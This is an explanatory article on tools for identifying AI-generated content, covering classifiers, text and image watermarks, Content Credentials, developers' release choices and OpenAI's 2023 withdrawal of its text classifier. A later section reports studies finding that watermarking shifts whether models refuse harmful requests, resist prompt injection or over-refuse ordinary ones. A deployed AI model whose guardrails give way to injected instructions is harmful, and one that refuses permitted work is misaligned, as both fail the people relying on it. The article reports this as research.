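# Why AI Developers Release, Withhold or Withdraw Tools for Identifying AI-Generated Content

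## What are provenance and detection tools, and what can a developer decide about them?

Provenance and detection tools help people find out whether an AI system produced a piece of text, an image, a recording or a video. Provenance is the history of a piece of content: what made it, when, and what has changed since. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies whose models produce much of this material also build many of the tools for recognising it. Since 2023 they have released some of those tools to everyone, restricted others to approved users, and withdrawn one after less than six months. Since August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated.

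There are three kinds of tools. A classifier is a model that estimates from style and statistics whether AI made something, without relying on a mark placed in advance. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to content during generation, which a matching detector can find. Content Credentials are signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. "Detector" is the general term for any tool that reports whether content carries a mark or looks AI-generated.

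### Classifiers

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote a student's essay can paste the essay into a classifier and get back a label or a score. The classifier compares the wording with patterns it learned from examples, because it has no record of where the essay came from. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes how the company built one. OpenAI collected human writing, divided each text into a prompt and a response, had models from several developers answer the same prompts, and trained a language model on the resulting pairs. Both texts in a pair were on the same topic, so the classifier could not tell them apart by subject alone.

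Anyone with the skill to train a classifier can run one, and outside companies such as Pangram sell them. A classifier needs no help from the developer of the model it is meant to detect, so it can in principle cover models whose output carries no mark. But a positive result shows only that a text resembles AI output, and some people write that way themselves. A negative result is also weak evidence. OpenAI warned that editing could defeat its classifier and that results were very unreliable for passages under 1,000 characters. Nor can a classifier identify the source of a text such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

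Two figures describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. For a watermark detector, the same rates apply to marked and unmarked items. OpenAI tested its classifier on a deliberately hard set of English texts and measured a detection rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%. A developer can lower the false-positive rate by requiring more confidence before the tool flags anything, but this also lowers the detection rate, so neither figure means much alone. To work out the probability that a flagged essay is AI-generated, a teacher would need both rates and also what share of all the essays are AI-generated.

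What counts as an error also depends on the question a detector is used to answer. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes a classifier meant to recognise images from the company's own model, DALL·E 3. It caught about 98% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' models. Those flags are wrong if the classifier is used to identify DALL·E 3 images, but correct if it is used to detect any AI-generated image.

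### Watermarks

Someone who suspects that a photograph is AI-generated can upload it to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google AI made it. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced the feature using a picture of a dog catching a frisbee over water. The app checks for SynthID, a watermark that Google's image models embed in the pixels. According to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?*, Google first offered SynthID in August 2023 to selected customers of its image generator, Imagen. PPC Land reports that Google extended it to text and video in May 2024.

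A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could equally continue with "overcast" or "grey". A secret value, called the key, determines many such choices, and someone who has the key can later test whether a passage fits the pattern.

Only the holder of the key, or someone to whom the holder grants access, can run the check. This gives the developer control over detection that it never has with classifiers, but it also limits what the check can find. Anthropic's key can help determine whether its model Claude probably had a part in a text, but it cannot show that a person or another company's model wrote it. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google's public SynthID Detector recognises marks from Google,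 OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. But Google states on the site's front page that the tool is not a general AI detector, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's model processed the content, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, but if Claude only corrects the commas, there may be too little watermarked text to detect. Google acknowledges that in very rare cases its detector can flag content that nobody watermarked.

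Content with no detectable watermark may be human-made, or it may come from a model whose developer was not watermarking output at the time. The passage may also be too short for detection, or editing or compression may have weakened the signal too much. Google therefore reports "Watermark not detected" and adds that this does not rule out AI.

### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the open standard behind Content Credentials. In its explainer, C2PA gives the example of Alice sending her friend Bob a video that contains alarming allegations. Bob opens the video in an application that reads Content Credentials and learns which organisation published it and that nobody has altered it since that organisation signed it. Although this example doesn't involve AI, AI developers use the same standard to label synthetic files, while camera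 manufacturers and news organisations use it to vouch for real footage.

Signing goes in steps:

1. The camera, editing program or AI system that makes the file writes a set of statements about it, which C2PA calls assertions: where and when the file originated, what edits followed, and whether an AI system carried out any of them.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the content. This is a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes the content even slightly.
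3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key. The signed bundle is the Content Credential, and it usually travels inside the file.

To check a file, a reading application computes the hash afresh and compares it with the one in the bundle, then uses the matching public key to test the signature. It relies on a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who owns the key. Secure websites have used the same kind of certificate for decades (C2PA, 2025). If these checks pass, the application shows the viewer an icon and the recorded history. A later edit in compatible software adds to that history. OpenAI demonstrated this with a DALL·E 3 picture of a caterpillar to which a user had added a Santa hat. The history included both the original creation and the edit.

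Anyone with compatible software can read a Content Credential, because the public key is not secret. A developer that attaches Content Credentials therefore in effect lets everyone check them.

A positive result means that a named signer vouched for this exact file. OpenAI argued in 2024 that this kind of metadata has no false positives because the signature is cryptographic. That holds for the signature, but C2PA states explicitly that a valid credential does not mean the recorded information is true, let alone that the picture shows a real scene.

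A missing credential means very little. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without one. Attaching credentials is optional, and ordinary handling, such as taking a screenshot or converting a file, can remove them. Text copied into an email has nowhere to store a credential. In a case study for the Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit organisation, OpenAI acknowledged that metadata helps viewers only if their browser or platform reads it.

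Developers therefore often combine the two kinds of mark. OpenAI gives its images both a Content Credential, which holds more detail, and a SynthID watermark, which is more likely to last. The combination helps less for text. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) found that no single method met all the requirements of Article 50(2), and that combining watermarks with signed metadata still left gaps.

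### The separate decisions

News that a company has "adopted watermarking" leaves out most of what it decided. The decision involves at least seven choices, and developers can differ on each one.

- Whether to mark output at all. In 2023 OpenAI offered the public a text classifier while leaving ChatGPT's own text unmarked.
- Which media to mark. OpenAI began with Content Credentials on images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records the later steps: image watermarks in May 2026, audio in July and text in October.
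- In which regions. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text wherever it offers Claude.
- Whether users may switch marking on or off. Business customers who reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can turn on text watermarks in any country, but the setting is off until they do, as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported. Where there is a switch, its default position probably decides how much text ends up marked.
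- Whether to offer a detector, to whom, and on what terms. OpenAI lets anyone check images, audio files and PDFs on a public web page, but accepts applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions. Google's SynthID Detector, which Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced as a standalone platform, is open to anyone who signs in, subject to daily limits and a ban on bulk checking by software.
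- Whether to publish the code. The Decoder reported that Google had released its text watermark as open source, and OpenAI plans to do the same with its own method, textGrain. Published code lets other developers mark their output. It does not let an outsider check Google's text, because the key stays secret.
- When to withdraw a tool or narrow it. OpenAI took its text classifier offline in July 2023. A narrowing can be much less visible. Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement of 2025 described a portal for selected testers that accepted text as well as images, audio and video; the version that Google opened to the public in October 2026 takes no text.

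Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that watermarks text more widely than it lets people check for the watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company watermarks text from all its listed models worldwide, including text that customers obtain through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Detection of those watermarks is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some enterprises that must verify their own output may apply. A reader outside these groups cannot test a suspicious paragraph for Claude's watermark, even though it may well contain one. Anyone can upload a file to the free Claude Content Checker, which reads Content Credentials.

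Google's position on text is similar. In a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent corrected an earlier answer after checking with the team, confirming that text from the Gemini API carries a SynthID watermark. But Google's public detector does not accept text, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes no text check for Gemini users. Turning on text watermarks in OpenAI's API does not give a customer permission to check for them.

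### Main decisions since January 2023

The table includes product decisions and one commitment, the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the EU Code), which details how to meet Article 50(2).

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2023 | OpenAI releases a free public classifier for text | OpenAI |
| 20 July 2023 | OpenAI withdraws the classifier | OpenAI |
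| August 2023 | Google launches SynthID image watermarks for selected customers | TechCabal |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI begins adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images | OpenAI |
| 7 May 2024 | OpenAI opens applications to test its DALL·E 3 image classifier | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google extends SynthID to text and video | PPC Land |
| 4 August 2024 | OpenAI states that it has developed a text watermark, which it leaves unreleased | OpenAI |
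| October 2024 | Google describes its text watermark in *Nature* | PPC Land |
| May 2025 | Google launches the SynthID Detector portal for selected testers | Rijo |
| 20 November 2025 | Google lets Gemini app users check images for SynthID | Kohli and Richardson |
| December 2025 | Google adds video checks to the Gemini app | Rijo |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images and previews a public verification tool | OpenAI |
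| July 2026 | Anthropic signs the EU Code | Anthropic |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI announces audio watermarks and opens audio checks to the public | OpenAI |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic announces text watermarks for future Claude models, worldwide | Anthropic |
| After 14 August 2026 | Anthropic extends text watermarks to older Claude models and offers detection in private preview | Anthropic |
| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI announces text watermarks for ChatGPT in the EU, with a detector by application only | Rijo |
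| 7 October 2026 | Google announces that its SynthID Detector is open to all, for images, video and audio | Simons |

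## How does a text watermark work, and what can it show?

A text watermark replaces the random numbers used to choose a language model's words with numbers that the developer can recompute later. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, if the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3 after "The weather today was cold and", a random number determines which word appears.

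A reader cannot tell where that random number came from. Anthropic compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knew pi and saw the full list of moves could work out that the players had probably used it.

### Aaronson's scheme

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out a way of doing this in 2022, while spending a year at OpenAI. A talk from that period, Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, outlined the idea, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) Aaronson gave the exact rule. For each new token, the server does the following:

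1. It feeds the secret key, the last few tokens of the text and each candidate for the next token into a pseudorandom function. This gives each candidate i a number r_i between 0 and 1. The same inputs always produce the same number, but to anyone without the key the numbers look random.
2. It calculates r_i^(1/p_i) for each candidate, where p_i is the probability that the model gave it.
3. It picks the candidate with the largest result.

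Suppose the function gives "overcast" 0.5 and "grey" 0.9. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.7), which is 0.37, and "grey" scores 0.9^(1/0.3), which is 0.70. "Grey" is chosen, even though the model gave "overcast" the higher probability. After different words, the function would return different numbers, and "overcast" would usually be chosen. Because of the exponent, the smaller p_i is, the closer r_i has to be to 1 for the word to be chosen.

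The rule chooses each token with exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. If r_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that r_i^(1/p_i) is below x is x^(p_i), and its probability density at x is p_i · x^(p_i − 1). For token i to be chosen with the value x, every other token's value must be below x. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i, so the chance of this is x^(1 − p_i). Multiplying the density by this chance gives p_i for every x, so the total over all values of x from 0 to 1 is also p_i. "Overcast" is therefore chosen 70% of the time and "grey" 30%, as in ordinary sampling.

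To check a text, someone with the key recomputes r for each token in it. They don't need the model or the prompt, because r depends only on the key and the words. Each token adds −ln(1 − r) to a score, so a token with an r of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with an r of 0.9 adds 2.30. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text, where r is high only by chance, and higher in marked text, because the rule favours tokens with a high r.

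Unmarked passages of 400 tokens score 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (the square root of 400), so a passage of that length that scores 480 is four standard deviations above the average. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) gives the exact distribution of scores in unmarked text, which is a gamma distribution. It implies that fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked passages of this length would score 480 or higher.

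One advantage of a watermark over a classifier is that the developer can calculate the false-positive rate in advance, and the rate doesn't depend on whether a person's style resembles a chatbot's. Sander and colleagues tested a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found false-positive rates close to or below those predicted. Their detectors count a repeated phrase only once, because each recurrence would otherwise add the same evidence again.

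Instead of using a watermark, a company that runs the model on its own servers could store every response and search for matches. Aaronson thought a searchable database would risk revealing what other people had used the model for. Like a classifier, it would also be unreliable for text that anyone might produce, such as a list of prime numbers.

### How later methods keep responses varied

Under Aaronson's rule, the same prompt and key always produce the same response, so a user who asks the model to try again gets an identical answer. The text can also loop, because a repeated run of words leads to the same next word each time. The methods that Google, OpenAI and Meta have since developed all leave part of the word choice to real chance.

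*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by holding a tournament between candidates. The key and the four preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. In a three-round tournament, the server draws eight candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same token may appear more than once. It pairs them and keeps the candidate with the higher number in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners using their numbers for the second round, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

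A single round with two candidates shows why this doesn't favour either word overall. If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "overcast" is chosen only if both draws are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the numbers are the other way round, it is chosen unless both draws are "grey", which has a probability of 0.91. The average of 0.49 and 0.91 is 0.70, the probability the model originally gave "overcast", so the key biases individual choices without changing the overall probability. Google detects the mark by averaging the numbers assigned to the words in a text. The average should be about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

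Each round adds evidence to the watermark but uses up some of the remaining randomness, so later rounds add less. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that length would need over a billion candidates, but software can adjust the probabilities round by round instead. A developer can strengthen the watermark further by letting more than two candidates compete in each match, but then the tilts no longer even out and the text may suffer. Gemini uses two, but its responses to a repeated prompt are still somewhat more alike than they would be without a watermark. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a variant of the same method.

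OpenAI says its textGrain system makes several adjusted sets of probabilities at each step, which average out to the original ones. The key selects one set, and the model then makes a fresh random draw from it. To use invented numbers, one set might give "overcast" 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, while another gives them 0.5 each, so the averages are still 0.7 and 0.3. A detector with the key can check whether the text contains the favoured words more often than chance would explain.

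OpenAI makes textGrain stronger for languages in which the mark is harder to detect. Presumably a stronger setting moves the sets further apart, so the final draw has less effect on the output and repeated responses are more alike. OpenAI built its own method because it wanted more control over the balance between detectability and variety than SynthID or Meta's TextSeal offered.

TextSeal, another method from 2026, keeps Aaronson's rule but switches at random between two keys. By default, it uses the main key for 90% of tokens. The other 10% are enough to change how a response continues, and a more even split gives more variety but a weaker signal. The detector adds up evidence from both keys, giving more weight to points where the model had several plausible options. It can also search a long document for marked stretches. When Sander and colleagues hid 400 marked tokens in Wikipedia text,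 a score for the whole document was no longer statistically significant once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, but the search still found the marked stretch in a document of 12,000 tokens.

It is hard to say which method is best, because each company's comparison favours its own method and the set-ups differ. Google found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, Meta found TextSeal easier to detect than SynthID-Text, and OpenAI found that textGrain caught at least as many marked samples as SynthID-Text. Meta's main comparison, for example, ran SynthID-Text with 10 rounds and a simple detector, whereas Google mostly used 30 rounds and has also developed a trained detector. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the field has no agreed protocol for such tests, so results from different developers are not comparable.

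### Why some passages carry little signal

All these methods need more than one plausible next token. In the interview with AXRP, Aaronson used the example of "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT assigned "hill" a probability of more than 99%. The key can hardly change the outcome there, so "hill" is no evidence of a watermark. In Aaronson's score, a token with a probability of 100% adds 1 on average, exactly as in unmarked text. When two tokens are equally likely, the chosen one adds 1.5 on average, and when ten are equally likely, it adds about 2.9.

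Factual passages therefore carry little signal. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark because the original text already determines nearly every word. Code is difficult to watermark too, since replacing one term with another often breaks the program, although comments allow more freedom.

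Longer passages are easier to detect because evidence builds up faster than noise. The 400-token passage above averaged 1.2 per token and was four standard deviations above chance. A 100-token passage with the same average would score 120, only two standard deviations above chance, and about 3% of unmarked passages of that length would score at least that high. If the average were 1.1, it would take 1,600 tokens, or roughly 1,200 English words, to reach four standard deviations. Aaronson proved more generally that the length needed grows with the inverse square of the text's average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are, so halving the entropy means the detector needs four times as much text.

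In 2022 Aaronson reported that OpenAI's prototype needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Nemecek and colleagues got weaker results from the public version of SynthID-Text, which they ran on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. It did barely better than chance on code at any length. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so there was nothing in them to detect.

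Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may well do better than this, because the researchers used a simple scoring method and couldn't test the companies' systems. But even a better detector can't find a watermark where the model had no choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, so the problem could get worse as models improve. The EU Code allows for some of these limits by not requiring watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens.

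Extensive rewriting or translation of a marked text also weakens the signal.

### Involvement and authorship

A watermark detector measures how closely a text's words follow the key, not where its ideas came from. If a student spends a week on an essay and then has Claude rephrase every sentence, the result carries a strong watermark because Claude chose the words. Another student might ask Claude for a thesis, an outline and the main arguments, then write the essay alone. That essay carries no watermark, although more of its thinking came from the model. A school that treats a positive result as proof of cheating would punish only the first student.

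A passage may score higher only because it is longer or its subject is less technical, so a higher score doesn't show that the model contributed more. TextSeal's search can help identify which paragraphs passed through the model, but it doesn't help determine who came up with the ideas in them.

Mixed documents also weaken the guarantee about false positives. The calculated rate applies only to text with no watermark at all, so it doesn't cover an essay that a person wrote and a model partly revised. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text, though much writing is now produced this way.

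The published version of SynthID-Text contains no information about who used the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks don't either. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a developer could still trace text to a customer by giving each customer a separate key and seeing which one matched. No test on the text alone could rule this out. An independent party would have to inspect how the company manages its keys, and so far users can rely only on the companies' statements.

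### Does watermarking make the text worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the most prominent complaint online was that it would make Claude's code worse. There is some mathematical reason to doubt this, since a method that preserves the model's probabilities shouldn't make good words any rarer. But that guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, and a company may use the same key for a long time. Experiments are needed to determine whether the difference matters in practice.

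Google ran the largest such test. It sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. These ratings are a crude measure, because users choose whether to rate a response and may not notice a subtle error. So Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from the open model Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions, side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking with a 30-round tournament slowed generation by only 0.57%.

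Other developers report similar results. OpenAI found that watermarking changed its Astra model's benchmark scores by no more than the usual variation between runs, and that thumbs-down rates in ChatGPT didn't change. Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, but gave no figures when it announced the watermark. Meta reported that in 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times, and the rest were ties.

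The one problem Meta's tests found was that average scores on two coding benchmarks fell by about two points. On one of them, the extra failures all came from programs that left out a line importing a standard component. Sander and colleagues call these minor formatting omissions, and they found differences of a similar size when they changed only the random seed or the key. If the effect is real, though, users would notice it, because a program without that line doesn't run.

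The companies had an interest in these results, so the test by Nemecek and colleagues is a useful outside check. For each of 500 questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked one, and a second unwatermarked one from a different random seed, so that they could compare the watermark's effect with ordinary variation. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the seed. On code, the watermarked Gemma model passed 61.8% of tests and the unwatermarked one 61.4%. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a drop too large to put down to chance. The complaint about code therefore has some support for at least one model, but the effect is small.

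In September 2026 Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported tests of how SynthID-Text affects the safety behaviour of six models, using the version that preserves probabilities. The watermark changed whether models refused harmful requests and whether those refusals held up against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It also changed which software tools the models called and how correctly they called them. The size and direction of the effect depended on the model and the key. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than adjusting the sampling temperature did. Lasso sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems.

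This is compatible with the proof that watermarking preserves probabilities. Suppose a model would refuse a request 90% of the time, and a single early word determines whether it refuses. As in the weather example, one round of a tournament changes that 90% to either 81% or 99%, depending on the key. The average over many keys is still 90%. But if the developer keeps the same key, the probability for that request may shift the same way every time, and a model that complied once in ten attempts might now comply about twice. The model will become more likely to refuse other requests, so an overall safety score could stay level while individual guardrails become less dependable. Lasso found that changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals.

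Earlier academic work had pointed the same way. Verma, Phan and Trivedi tested two watermarking schemes on several models in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others began to refuse too many requests. A general loss of text quality did not explain these changes. When the system generated two to four watermarked responses and a separate model picked the best, most of the original behaviour came back and the watermark remained detectable. However, a developer using this method would have to generate several responses to every prompt.

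It is still unclear how far this applies to the chatbots people use. Users cannot switch off Claude's watermark, so they cannot compare its responses with unwatermarked ones. OpenAI's API customers can turn textGrain on and off, so outsiders could now run Lasso's comparison on a commercial model.

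## Why did OpenAI release a text classifier and withdraw it within six months?

OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing low accuracy, but it had published the poor accuracy figures on the day of the launch. Its statements best fit the explanation that the launch was a trial to find out whether a weak detector could still be useful. OpenAI then seems to have decided that the risk of students being wrongly accused was too great. This is partly inference, because its statements don't explain why it withdrew the tool when it did.

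### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released the classifier on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) reported that New York City, Los Angeles and other large school districts had already begun to block the chatbot.

Anyone with an OpenAI account could use the classifier free of charge. The user pasted in at least 1,000 characters of text, roughly 150 to 250 words, and got one of five verdicts. Each verdict corresponded to a range of scores between 0 and 1. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists these ranges, along with the results on OpenAI's deliberately hard test set:

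| Verdict: AI-generated? | Score | Share of human-written texts | Share of AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | Above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

The bottom row contains the two figures that OpenAI publicised. The other rows show that only a fifth of the human-written texts got either of the "unlikely" verdicts, so a student who wrote an essay without AI could easily fail to be cleared. In a batch with equal numbers of human and AI texts of this difficulty, about 74% of those labelled "likely" would be AI-written, but so would 29% of those labelled "very unlikely".

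Given one AI-written and one human-written text from its ordinary validation set, the classifier scored the AI text higher about 97% of the time. On the hard set this fell to 66%, where guessing would achieve 50%. The previous OpenAI classifier's figures were 95% and 43%, so the new one was an improvement, but its performance still depended heavily on the text people gave it.

The human-written training texts came from Wikipedia, a collection of web pages OpenAI gathered in 2019, and answers people had written to help train an earlier model, InstructGPT. None of these sources is much like a school essay. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not evaluated the tool on student essays, chat transcripts or automated disinformation campaigns, or thoroughly tested it on text written jointly by a person and a model.

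OpenAI warned users not to base decisions mainly on the classifier. It recommended the tool only for English, called it unreliable on code, and said it could be extremely confident in wrong predictions about texts unlike its training data.

### Why release a tool this weak?

Teachers had asked OpenAI for a classifier, its policy research director, Lama Ahmad, told CNN's Kelly in *ChatGPT creator rolls out ‘imperfect’ tool to help teachers spot potential cheating*. Ahmad advised them to take the results "with a grain of salt". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, hoped the tool would start conversations about AI literacy and perhaps deter people from passing off AI text as their own. He also linked the release to a debate about whether people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI.

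OpenAI said in its announcement that it released the classifier to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one were useful, and it provided a form for teachers, students and parents. It thought good classifiers could help against disinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty and chatbots posing as people.

OpenAI probably also had a commercial interest, though it didn't mention one. Schools were blocking ChatGPT, and a detector might reassure them. Although OpenAI had just described its detector as unreliable, Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, told O'Brien and Gecker that districts like Page's would eventually unblock ChatGPT, especially once the detector was in place.

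The warnings were also difficult to follow. A teacher who saw "likely AI-generated" was supposed to treat it as one piece of evidence among many, but often had little other evidence. Ahmad suggested that teachers might compare an essay with the student's earlier work. The classifier's results came without reasons that a teacher could check or a student could dispute, and Leike said that even OpenAI didn't fundamentally know which patterns it relied on.

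### What changed by July?

The classifier was available for 170 days. OpenAI announced its withdrawal in a short note added to the original launch post, saying that from 20 July the tool was "no longer available due to its low rate of accuracy". The company said it was working to incorporate feedback and researching better provenance techniques for text, and had committed to developing ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The old link to the tool led to a "Page Not Found" message (Goodwin, 2023, *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*).

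OpenAI published no new test results with the note. If the accuracy figures were the same as in January, either how people used the tool or how OpenAI judged it must have changed.

OpenAI's later advice to teachers, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, is the best evidence for the view that the company worried about people relying on the classifier more than it had advised. In it, OpenAI explains that its research did not show detectors to be reliable enough, given that teachers could be making judgments with lasting consequences for students. OpenAI describes what teachers might do and cites no cases, so the advice is not evidence that the classifier led to any particular false accusation.

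In the same advice, OpenAI said it had found indications that its classifier could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language and students whose writing was formulaic or concise. Its launch post in January had warned about texts in other languages, but not about English written by these students. An overall false-positive rate of 9% is more troubling if the errors fall mainly on one group, so this finding could have changed the company's mind even if the overall figures stayed the same. OpenAI doesn't say when it noticed the pattern.

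Embarrassment may also have contributed to the withdrawal. In the April 2023 interview with AXRP, Aaronson, a co-author of the classifier announcement, said people were having fun finding that detectors labeled Shakespeare, the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible as AI-generated. That month a Twitter user posted a similar result for the US Constitution and demanded an explanation from OpenAI. According to TechHQ, Edward Tian, the founder of the detection company GPTZero, explained that the Constitution appears so often in the training data of language models that they have learned to produce text like it. Famous documents are therefore a poor guide to how a detector treats ordinary essays, but the screenshots were easy to understand and share. OpenAI now uses Shakespeare and the Declaration as examples of the classifier's errors. It has not said that bad publicity influenced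 the withdrawal.

Better language models may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The classifier's launch tests had already shown that it did worse on text from larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-4 six weeks later, in March. Aaronson expected this trend to continue. A language model learns to predict what a person would write, so as models improve, an unchanged classifier should become less accurate, and its developer has to keep improving it "just to stay in place". The argument is plausible, but without a published test of the classifier on GPT-4's text, nobody outside the company can tell how much accuracy it had lost by July.

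Some journalists instead linked the withdrawal to the voluntary commitments from OpenAI and other AI companies that the White House announced the next day, 21 July. Analytics India Magazine called the timing "curious". OpenAI's note mentions a commitment on audio and visual content, so the company evidently had the agreement in mind when it wrote the note. It may not have wanted to promise better tools while still offering a bad one, but the dates are the only evidence for this.

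The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI might have released a poor detector to show that detectors in general don't work. This is speculation, and it fits badly with the effort OpenAI put into improving on its previous classifier. But the company did later discourage the use of detectors. In a guide for the new school year in 2023, it answered the question of whether they work with "In short, no", as Entrepreneur reported. In the current version, OpenAI has softened this to "not in our experience" and declines to comment on other developers' tools, although the same page later still states flatly that such tools cannot identify AI-generated content accurately.

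### Why other companies kept selling classifiers

Tian, then a student at Princeton, had released GPTZero before OpenAI's classifier came out. More than 95,000 people had tried GPTZero by the end of January, and Tian told Kelly that demand among teachers was "incredible". Two weeks after OpenAI's launch, Turnitin (2023), whose plagiarism software many universities already used, announced a detector. In the company's lab, the detector had identified 97% of writing by ChatGPT and GPT-3, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

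Turnitin turned the feature on for its customers on 4 April 2023, and it checked new submissions automatically. Its chief executive, Chris Caren, said teachers had called accurate detection their first priority, a justification much like OpenAI's. But Turnitin was far more confident about the results. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, said the software flagged writing only at 98% confidence, according to eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023).

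A high confidence threshold does not guarantee few false positives. OpenAI's classifier labeled a text "likely AI-generated" only if it scored above 0.98, yet it still gave that label to 9% of the human-written texts in its hard test set. A classifier's confidence is reliable only when the texts resemble those its developer used to calibrate it.

Turnitin had some grounds for expecting better results because its task was narrower. OpenAI's tool accepted any English text from anyone, while Turnitin trained its model on academic writing for use on academic writing. According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), the sample took account of second-language learners and less common subjects such as anthropology.

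The gap between the two companies' figures also reflects what each chose to publish. OpenAI highlighted its results on a hard test set rather than its strong validation result, while Turnitin advertised results from its own laboratory. Neither announcement compared the two detectors on the same texts, so the figures can't show how much better Turnitin's was.

Turnitin also found problems with its AI detector, which processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks. False positives were more common when the software attributed less than 20% of a paper to AI, so Turnitin added an asterisk to scores below 20%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Just under a tenth of the submissions scored 20% or more. If the rest were all human-written, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean roughly 350,000 wrongly flagged papers.

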